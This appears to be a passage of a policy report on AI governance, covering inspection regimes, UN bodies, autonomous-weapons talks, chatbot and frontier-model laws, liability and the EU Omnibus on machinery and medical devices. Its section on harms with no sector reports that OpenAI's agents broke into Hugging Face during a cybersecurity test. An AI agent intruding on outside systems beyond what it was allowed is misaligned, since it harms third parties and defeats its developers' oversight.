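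A finished model is much harder to control than plutonium. A thief can copy its weights over a network and leave the original in place, so an inspector who finds nothing missing can't rule out theft. The computation needed to train a dangerous model can also fall as methods improve. If it halved each year, after five years a developer could train an equally capable model with 1/32 of the computation, or about 360 chips. Inspecting only large sites could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it for long.

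Inspectors would also have to find out what a data centre is doing. The same chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that plans cyberattacks, and no test of a model's danger is as clear as weighing plutonium. Companies would object to foreign officials examining their code.

The political bargain may be the hardest part to copy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, while the others give them up in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI version might ask most countries to give up building the most capable models in return for access to American and Chinese ones. Governments that already resent following other countries' rules would have good reason to refuse.

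Even with this bargain, inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Still, nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than many people feared in the 1960s.

### What exists in late 2026

No international body can yet inspect an AI developer. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel, and it later appointed 40 experts to serve on the panel in a personal capacity. The panel studies non-military AI and may not prescribe policy, but governments cannot edit its findings. In its preliminary report, released in July 2026, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act (reported in Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

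The UN's AI panel has to satisfy both scientists and governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority if they sacrifice either scientific credibility or political legitimacy.

Governments discuss the panel's work at a second new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) credits the Dialogue with treating all countries as formal equals but notes that this makes agreement harder. The first meeting produced an 18-page summary and no binding commitments. Its chairs acknowledged that governments still disagreed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).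 The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, is supposed to produce common understandings on priorities.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has gone further and written a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain, the United States and Israel were among the first to sign. Signatories are bound by its duties only if they also ratify it, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

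The convention requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply its duties to public authorities but may choose other measures for private companies. It excludes national defence and exempts national security activities. These concessions made it easier for countries with very different laws to sign, but they also let two countries comply while treating a refused loan applicant quite differently.

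### The autonomous weapons talks

If breadth were the main obstacle to strong treaties, a treaty on one subject should be easier to agree on. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a test of that idea. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties.

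At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). It counted 130 supporters worldwide and only about a dozen opponents (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026).

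The United States and Russia could block legal rules on AI weapons because the convention's members decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected even the word "negotiate". The conference instead told a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it would be binding.

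UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), although it missed Guterres's 2026 deadline for starting negotiations. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts may still produce a useful text, but Russia or the United States can block that too.

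Supporters could leave the forum, as the landmine campaigners did. The treaty they won in 1997 has more than 150 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons might face similar pressure if the major military powers did not join, though it could still stop its members from buying or making such weapons.

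### Are broad frameworks too slow?

Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps*, by a former South Korean delegate to UN cybersecurity talks, argues that governments should improve rules for particular fields instead of designing one framework for AI. The UN began discussing cybersecurity as a matter of international security in 1998. According to the delegate, governments took until 2015 to establish that international law, including the law of war, applies online. The talks failed two years later and then split into rival groups, one favoured by the United States and the other by Russia. By 2021 the delegates struggled to agree even on administrative reports.

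The UN vehicle forum, by contrast, took about two years to write cybersecurity rules for cars. The delegate concludes that small, specific steps work better than comprehensive ones, but acknowledges that the two bodies had different purposes.

Different incentives weaken the comparison between car standards and cybersecurity agreements. Carmakers want to sell the same car in many countries, so common rules save them money. Governments that spy on each other's computers would have to give something up under a strict cybersecurity agreement. The autonomous weapons talks stalled even though their subject was narrow. Agreement seems to depend at least as much on whether powerful states expect to gain from a rule as on how much the rule covers.

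### A regime for the gravest risks

Defenders of an international regime can accept much of this criticism and propose a narrower regime. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body could cover a set of linked high-risk issues, such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare and AI that outperforms people at every task, or only the hardware behind powerful models. The OpenAI leaders likewise wanted individual countries, rather than the agency they proposed, to decide questions such as what a chatbot may say.

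Such a regime would avoid most disputes about values, since governments can disagree about privacy or fair lending and still want to keep AI out of terrorists' hands. It could also begin with the few countries that host the largest developers and make the most advanced chips. The UN dialogue could give other countries a say, although they would have little power over those few.

A regime that started with only a few countries would not end arbitrage, because a developer could move to any country outside it that had enough chips. Members would need to restrict chip exports to countries that refused inspection, much as nuclear suppliers restrict sales of sensitive equipment.

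The gravest risks also differ in how much governments gain from taking them. An army may want autonomous weapons or AI for cyberattacks because they give it an advantage, but no government gains from an agent it cannot control. An agreement on containing agents during tests therefore has better prospects than a ban on military AI, although rivals may still skimp on safety if they think it will slow them down.

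The United States and China have already reached one narrow understanding of this kind. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on any way to verify compliance.

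## Whether general-purpose models fall between sector rules

No international body can yet inspect the developers of powerful models, so inspection is left to national law. Defenders of sector rules would leave most of it to the regulators of each field. Critics answer that a sector regulator supervises a particular kind of use, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. The same model may draft a contract, explain a blood test and keep a lonely pensioner company. No regulator covers some of these uses, and some dangers arise before anybody uses the model, for example while its developer is still testing it.

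A government could solve either problem without solving the other. Companion chatbots show how well narrow rules can cover a use that no regulator was watching, while frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) show what those rules leave uncovered when there is no particular use to regulate.

### Why medical law misses most chatbots

People tell chatbots about grief, panic and thoughts of suicide that they might otherwise discuss with a therapist. Medical-device law rarely covers these conversations, because it depends on what a manufacturer intends its product to do. In the United States, software generally counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and regulators infer that intention largely from the company's claims. EU law similarly relies on the purpose the manufacturer states in its instructions and advertising.

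Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same model, and the chatbots give identical answers. Medical-device law applies to the one sold as a treatment for depression but probably not to the one sold as a companion available at any hour, although a user in crisis runs the same risk with both. The difference is their intended use, which is a sensible test for most products. Without it, a kitchen knife would count as a surgical instrument whenever someone operated with it. But the test works badly for a product whose maker invites people to use it for almost anything.

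Illinois regulated the service instead of the device. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, including through AI. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The bill became law on 1 August 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025).

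The label still matters in Illinois because the act exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". The provider of a general chatbot that consoles a grieving user could claim this exemption. But a court might doubt that a conversation counts as "materials", and the act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve a person's mental health. Until a court rules on the wording, providers of general chatbots cannot be sure whether they have to comply.

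### Rules for companion chatbots

New York has written two laws on companion chatbots, and the second largely drops purpose as a test of which systems are covered. The first, the State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could plausibly describe its product that way.

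Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second law in October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It keeps an exemption for customer service and technical help, but only for chatbots that cannot respond on other topics. A bank could therefore lose the exemption if its customer-service chatbot would also discuss a teenager's loneliness.

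California based its definition on capability from the start. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A second Californian law, Adam's Law, keeps this definition. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it also applies to products that weren't designed for companionship.

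China's December 2025 draft rules on companion chatbots targeted addiction and other psychological harms (Singer and Sheehan, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, 2026). The final measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists several exclusions, including customer service, work assistants and study tools, provided they involve no such interaction.

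| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Anyone who offers therapy, and therapists who use AI | Have a licensed professional conduct the therapy | In force since August 2025 |
| New York's first law | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a person | In force since November 2025 |
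| California's SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Publish and follow a self-harm protocol; give known minors break reminders every three hours | In force since January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 |
| China's measures | Services that imitate a person and offer ongoing emotional interaction | Offer minors no virtual partners or relatives; contact a guardian or emergency contact in a crisis; assess safety before launch | In force since July 2026 |
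| New York's second law | Most conversational generative AI | Withhold twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature from minors | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California's Adam's Law | The same chatbots as SB 243; most duties apply only if children may use them | Determine users' ages or protect everyone as a minor; assess risks before release; undergo independent audits | Takes effect in January 2027; most duties start in July 2027 |

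The definitions matter most for a general chatbot that becomes a companion without being designed as one. A 15-year-old might ask one for help with algebra after school, then tell it at midnight that she wants to hurt herself. Medical-device law probably requires nothing of the provider. Under New York's first law, the provider could argue that it sells a study tool. In California, the provider must refer her to a crisis service if the chatbot can sustain a relationship with her. Adam's Law will also require the provider to notify a linked parent or give her a direct way to reach a crisis line if the threat is credible and imminent. In China, the provider would have to contact her guardian or emergency contact, but only if the service counts as emotional interaction.

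A real case followed a similar course. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to his parents' lawsuit, he had started using it for schoolwork. Adam's Law is named after him. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

Adam's Law also removes a reason for companies not to find out their users' ages. SB 243 gives extra protection to a user whom the company "knows is a minor", so a company that never asks has fewer duties. From July 2027, a company that does not determine users' ages must treat them all as children. Eichen and Leong explain that an app can usually rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system, but a website may need another method, such as estimating age from a face. Adults therefore lose some privacy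 or some features so that companies can protect children.

A broad definition can also impose restrictions on products they don't suit. New York's second law will prohibit chatbots from offering minors personal opinions or implying a professional relationship with them. It will also prohibit chatbots from using information about a child's health or personal life more than twelve hours after the child shared it. Those restrictions make sense for a virtual boyfriend, but a tutoring program might break the law if it adapted a lesson on Tuesday for a pupil who had mentioned her dyslexia on Monday.

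China's narrower definition does not cover such a tutor, but companies must judge when help with homework has become emotional interaction. Article 31 of the Chinese measures requires a service that involves health or finance to obey the regulators of those fields as well, so a companion app that began recommending investments would have two sets of duties. This addresses the fear that a technology-specific rule would displace the expertise of sector regulators.

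The penalties vary as much as the definitions. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day under the first law and $25,000 per violation under the second. California lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* singles out this provision because the claims could add up. China caps fines for these services at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Chinese officials can also order a provider to close its service, and app stores must check an app's safety assessment before listing it. Large companies probably worry more about these measures than about the fine.

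These laws show that narrow rules can reach a use that no regulator had claimed. California passed SB 243 less than three years after ChatGPT's release, but children had already come to harm by then. A general AI law would not necessarily have protected them sooner. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but otherwise mainly requires providers of such chatbots to disclose that users are talking to a machine.

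Nobody yet knows how well the new rules work. From July 2027, California will publish how often each company referred users to crisis services, but that number could rise because more users are in distress or because companies have become better at noticing it.

### Rules that apply to the model itself

Legislators could define companion chatbots by their use. Some dangers exist before anyone deploys a model, and to address these, several governments have attached duties to the model itself, usually if its training computation exceeds a threshold.

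The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and sets two levels of duties. Every provider must document its model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from its high capabilities.

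Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A provider can contest the presumption that a model above the Act's computation threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in this class if its capabilities justify it.

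The common estimate for training a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in training. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It therefore crosses the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but not the American states' 10<sup>26</sup>. To cross that one, its developer would have to train it on about 83 trillion tokens.

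For the chapter's first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

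California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier-model laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined in the act as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. They must also report on each new model by the time they release it, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The act protects employees who report dangers, and a violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. But developers don't need the state's approval to release a model, so the act relies more on public disclosure than on inspection.

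New York's law takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to write safety plans and report threatening incidents within 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). Developers will register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Their fees will support the office. A government can evidently put a team for frontier models inside a sector regulator, even though the team's mandate has little to do with finance.

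The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, which AI companies made in September 2026 when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know those standards. Missing the December deadline would not itself break the law, although a regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

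None of these measures depends on how customers use a model. Britain and Japan, which both declined to write one law for all AI risks, are planning similar duties. This is strong evidence that governments do not expect sector regulators to manage frontier models alone, whatever they think about credit scoring or medicine.

### A harm with no sector

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. No customer was using the agents, and OpenAI was not lending money, treating patients or transporting passengers, so no sector regulator had a reason to supervise the test. Criminal law prohibits breaking into computers, but prosecutors usually have to prove that a person intended the break-in.

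The incident may have exposed a gap in Europe's general law too. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its provider puts it on the market. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue this exemption covers tests like OpenAI's. The legislators presumably wanted to spare researchers paperwork on models that might never be released, but a model that can act over the internet can affect outside systems while it is still being tested.

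A reasonable counterargument is that the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This duty could apply if the agents ran on a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, but the exemption would be harder to overcome if they ran only on an unreleased model. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December 2026 into OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed similar incidents.

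California's frontier law deals with this situation more directly, because developers' plans must cover catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that it evades oversight. The duty to report incidents is narrower, covering loss of control over a model only if somebody is killed or injured. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but a break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside both provisions.

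These gaps have the same cause. Sector rules start to apply when somebody uses a system in a particular field, and most of the AI Act starts to apply when a provider puts a system or model on the market. Making a law more general does not make it apply earlier, so legislators also have to decide when in a model's development the law's duties should begin.

### What existing law can do

Defenders of the sectoral approach reply that a company with no sector regulator still has to obey the law. Consumer, product and tort law (the law of compensation for harm) apply to AI developers as they do to toy makers, without requiring a definition of AI. Following Easterbrook's advice to improve general law would also mean relying on these laws.

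American authorities are now testing this reply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy. They sued under their own consumer protection laws, so they did not have to wait for a chatbot law.

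Product law may also apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a product liability claim against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over her son's death. The judge declined at that stage to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court decided whether a chatbot is a product. In the EU, a revised directive covering products sold after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that injure people.

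California's suit against OpenAI goes further, because the victims of the break-in were not OpenAI's customers. The state filed it on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Foreseeability is a familiar idea in negligence law. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding who should pay for a sunken barge, reasoned that an owner is careless if he omits a precaution for which

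*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Imagine that cutting a test off from the internet costs $1 million, and that leaving it connected creates a 2 percent chance of $100 million in damage. The expected loss is $2 million, so the developer should have cut the connection. A judge could reach this result without any AI statute, and the formula works equally well for a model, a barge or a lift.

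However, courts need a value for *P* to apply the formula, and the best evidence for it is usually in the developer's files. Courts can order a company to hand over records only if it made them. Requiring developers to test models, document the results and report incidents would therefore make negligence law more effective.

Liability also has limits that better records cannot remove. It compensates people only after the harm, and a company can lose no more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage would pay for at most 5 percent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Courts also restrict claims for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not sue in negligence for lost income when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Companies that lose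 business because of a cyberattack might face the same obstacle, although a state suing to protect the public may have other grounds.

Consumer law has a different weakness, which is that the victim may not be a consumer. A parent who pays for a chatbot is plainly a consumer, and so is a user who believed a false claim about its safety, but Hugging Face was not a customer in the attack by the agents. The FTC could argue that the break-in endangered Hugging Face's users, or that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards, but either argument is less direct than a case about a chatbot's conversations with a child.

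### What would settle the dispute

A judgment in California's suit would be the most useful evidence. If the court holds OpenAI liable under law that predates these models, the ruling will support the view that existing law can cover harm that falls in no sector and involves no sale. The remaining arguments for frontier-model laws would then be that they prevent harm and produce information. If the court dismisses the suit because a developer owes no duty to strangers, or because the law does not compensate this type of damage, the gap is real and legislators will have to fill it. A settlement would leave the question open, as it did for Character.AI.

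In Europe, the answer depends on how the Commission, and eventually the EU's courts, read the research exemption. If they decide developers must control systemic risks during testing, the general law already covers what happened at Hugging Face. If they decide the exemption protects the developers, Europe will need to amend its general law for the same reason others would need to add to their sector rules.

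Evidence on companion chatbots will come from which products are involved in harm after the new rules start. If most serious cases involve products that the laws cover, the problem is compliance, and better enforcement may be enough. If cases start to appear in exempt products, such as the video-game characters and voice assistants that SB 243 leaves out, companies or users will have moved to products outside the laws' definitions, and legislators will have to keep rewriting those definitions.

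## Whether a general law duplicates sector rules: machinery and medical devices in the EU

Makers of machines and medical devices complain that their AI is subject to too many rules. A robot that uses AI to avoid hitting workers must comply with the EU's machinery rules, and the AI Act would have added its own duties. Software that looks for tumours in scans must comply with both medical-device law and the Act. Both industries asked the EU to put all their AI requirements into their own sector's law.

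In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, legislators agreed for machinery but refused for medical devices. The European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's first high-risk duties would have begun. The two sectors now make a useful comparison, although neither has yet had to apply the new AI rules.

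### Two sections of one annex

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws under which a safety component or a whole product can be high-risk. The list has two sections, and the duties depend on which section the law is in.

Section A includes toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Their manufacturers must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly, as well as the law for their own products. Section B has included cars, trains and aircraft since the Act passed in 2024. Almost none of the Act applies to AI in these products. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under each sector's law.

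A carmaker therefore follows one set of rules, while a lift maker follows two. But the carmaker has no new AI duties until the Commission writes them, and legislators have to find every part of the sector's law where such duties might belong. They missed some in aviation, so the Omnibus had to add the instruction to seven more articles for aviation law to fully cover the Act's requirements.

For products in Section A, a single assessment covers both the AI Act and the sector's own law. A lift maker, for example, follows the approval procedure in lift law, and the Act's requirements form part of that assessment. The maker can also add AI risks to its existing risk and quality systems. In recital 37 of the Omnibus (recitals are the introductory paragraphs that explain a law), the legislators wrote that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. In recital 42, they conceded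 that the Act and the machinery rules "might lead to overlaps".

### A camera that stops a machine

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that studies workplace risks, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Imagine a factory robot that stops when its camera sees a worker approaching. Engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If the camera, software and brakes together need *T* seconds to stop the robot, the worker covers

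*d* = 1.6 × *T*

metres in that time. With a stopping time of half a second, this is 0.8 metres, so the robot has to start stopping while the worker is at least that far from its reach. A machinery inspector would check this whether or not the camera used AI.

The calculation assumes that the camera detects the worker. If the developer trained the software mostly on images of people standing in orange vests, it may miss a mechanic kneeling in dark overalls, and good brakes would not help. The AI Act addresses this by requiring the developer to check that the training images suit the people and place where the system will operate. Both laws require a risk assessment, technical documents and instructions, but the AI Act covers training data in more detail.

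The overlap will grow on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, which covers software, autonomous systems and AI, replaces a directive from 2006. The Omnibus moved this regulation from Section A to Section B. Recital 42 justifies the move by the "specific nature of machinery" and the need for simpler rules, but does not explain how machinery differs from lifts and toys, which stay in Section A.

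Machine makers will still have AI duties, which the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (detailed rules that legislators authorise it to write). These rules must reflect the AI Act's seven requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the Act's own duties begin for Section A products. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. The Commission has less freedom than it has with aircraft, because it must keep protection consistent with the Act, whereas for aircraft it only has to take the Act into account.

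At least one protection could still disappear. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 26 no longer applies to AI that is high-risk only as part of a machine, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. EU workplace law has long required employers to consult workers about how new equipment affects their health and safety. That requirement partly overlaps with Article 26, but it does not specifically require employers to say that the equipment uses AI.

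Civil society groups have wider objections. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the European digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International and others, argues that machinery law was not designed to deal with bias, surveillance or the pace of work. The AI Act still covers part of this, because Annex III classes a system that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk based on its use, and moving machinery to Section B does not change that. The objection is stronger if one camera both stops a robot and records how fast each person works, because a manufacturer might present the whole system as safety equipment.

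The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component for all products. The definition now excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. Software that plans a robot's movements to save electricity would normally be excluded, but not if a fault could make the robot's arm hit a worker. EDRi fears that companies will label risky systems as efficiency tools. The exception for dangerous failures limits this risk because it depends on the effects of a failure, not on the system's label, but the company is the first to judge whether a failure would be dangerous.

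### Medical devices

The Commission made two different proposals for medical devices within a month. On 19 November 2025 its digital department proposed the Omnibus, which would have kept AI devices under the Act's high-risk duties but delayed those duties. On 16 December its health department proposed moving devices to Section B, as part of a wider revision of device law that Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* describes. The Commission would have had to take the Act's requirements into account in later rules. But no draft of those rules existed, as Palmieri and Nolte point out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?*

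Parliament went further in March 2026. It supported moving AI requirements for regulated products into sector law more generally, which would have taken thirteen delegated acts, according to an open letter from EDRi (2026). The letter's signatories objected that this would complicate the Act and weaken protection in medical AI. The deal of 7 May kept devices in Section A, as the Council, which represents national governments, had wanted. MedTech Europe, the industry association, reports this outcome with regret in *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

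MedTech Europe argues that device law is already rigorous and that the AI Act adds paperwork without raising the standard. The EU's medical-device group and its AI board disagree. In guidance cited by the Petrie-Flom Center, they accept that device law covers the risks of medical software but say it does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

A skin-cancer tool shows why this might matter. Suppose a manufacturer tests it on 1,000 patients with melanoma, of whom 900 have light skin and 100 have dark skin. The tool finds 855 of the cancers in the first group and 60 in the second. Its overall sensitivity is

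(855 + 60) / 1,000 = 91.5 percent,

which would meet a target of 90 percent. But it misses 5 percent of the cancers on light skin and 40 percent of those on dark skin. A careful device inspector might ask for separate results. The AI Act makes this problem harder to overlook, because it requires the manufacturer to examine its data for bias and for gaps.

The May compromise keeps such duties but lets the Commission adopt delegated acts to limit those that duplicate product law. The Commission can do this for any product in Section A, including medical devices, where the sector's law gives equal or better protection and overall protection does not fall. It must adopt the acts by 2 August 2027. The table compares some of the duties it could limit with those in device law.

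| AI Act duty | Nearest duty in device law | Is it a good candidate for limiting? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the device's life | Mostly, if manufacturers also consider risks to people's rights |
| Data governance | Support the device's claims with clinical evidence | Less so, because good average results can hide gaps in the training data |
| Technical documentation | Keep a detailed file on design and testing | Mostly, with additions about how the model was trained |
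| Human oversight | Design the device for its intended users and give them instructions | Partly, because doctors also need to know when to distrust a result |
| Quality management | Run a quality system from design to monitoring after sale | Yes, for most of it |

The AI Act already takes this approach to incident reporting. When an AI medical device injures a patient, the manufacturer reports the injury under device law and doesn't have to report it again under the AI Act. It must file a separate report under the AI Act only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination.

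The compromise may not last. The revision of device law is still under way, and MedTech Europe wants legislators to use it to put all AI requirements for devices into that law.

### Why the two sectors got different answers

Politics explains much of the difference. MedTech Europe attributes the machinery exemption to sustained pressure from Germany, which has a large machine-building industry. EDRi, which opposed the exemption, gives a similar account. The Commission had formally proposed moving medical devices but not machinery, and legislators did the reverse.

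There is also a reasonable case for treating machinery and medical devices differently. People nearby will usually notice if a robot fails to stop, but a diagnostic tool can do worse for one group of patients for years before anyone compares the results. Device law requires checks that a product meets its safety specifications, but Palmieri and Nolte warn that a tool's performance can decline unnoticed as medical practice changes. Removing the general duties before their replacements exist is therefore riskier for devices than for machinery.

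But this reasoning does not explain why lifts stayed in Section A, since lifts fail at least as visibly as robots do. It also fits badly with the camera that misses a kneeling mechanic. That fault, like the skin-cancer tool's, comes from unsuitable training data, and a factory may not discover it until somebody is hurt.

### What duplication costs

The figure that industry quotes most often is much too high as a measure of duplication. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release from a technology industry association, welcomed the machinery move for saving a typical small or medium-sized company "up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs". Two months earlier, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) had used the same figure for the whole initial cost of complying with the AI Act, including certification and staff. If a quarter of that work repeated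 what machinery law requires, the saving would be €150,000. Most of the other costs could return when the delegated acts add AI duties to machinery law.

DIGITALEUROPE based its figure on *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which drew on interviews with 23 organisations. The study reports lower expected costs, of €100,000 to €300,000 a year. Even these estimates are uncertain, because the companies were predicting what they would spend on standards that did not yet exist. The €600,000 includes more than €200,000 for certification, which matches the estimate of a single medical technology company. DIGITALEUROPE therefore seems to have used a cost from medical devices, which stayed in Section A, to show what machine makers would save by leaving it. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of Germany's AI industry association.

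The interviews do support a more modest complaint, that even experienced healthcare companies found it hard to fit the AI Act's requirements together with device law. One company knew which rules applied to its imaging software but was unsure what would change if it added a language model. Healthcare companies also said that differences between sets of rules delayed their entry into the European market and made the United States a more attractive place to launch first.

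However, Kilian and colleagues also found that companies accustomed to device law were better prepared for the Act than companies in unregulated fields, because they already had systems for managing data and quality. Industry can take this as evidence that the laws have similar requirements. It also suggests that the Act adds less cost for these companies, since they can reuse much of their earlier work.

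Official figures offer little evidence about the machinery move, which was not in the Commission's original proposal. The Commission estimated that the proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026). More than half of this would have come from relaxing a duty to train staff about AI, and most of the rest from later deadlines. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, on the grounds that its amendments were technical.

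### More time

The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, and no later than these dates. Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted during the negotiations. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will then start even if the standards are late again.

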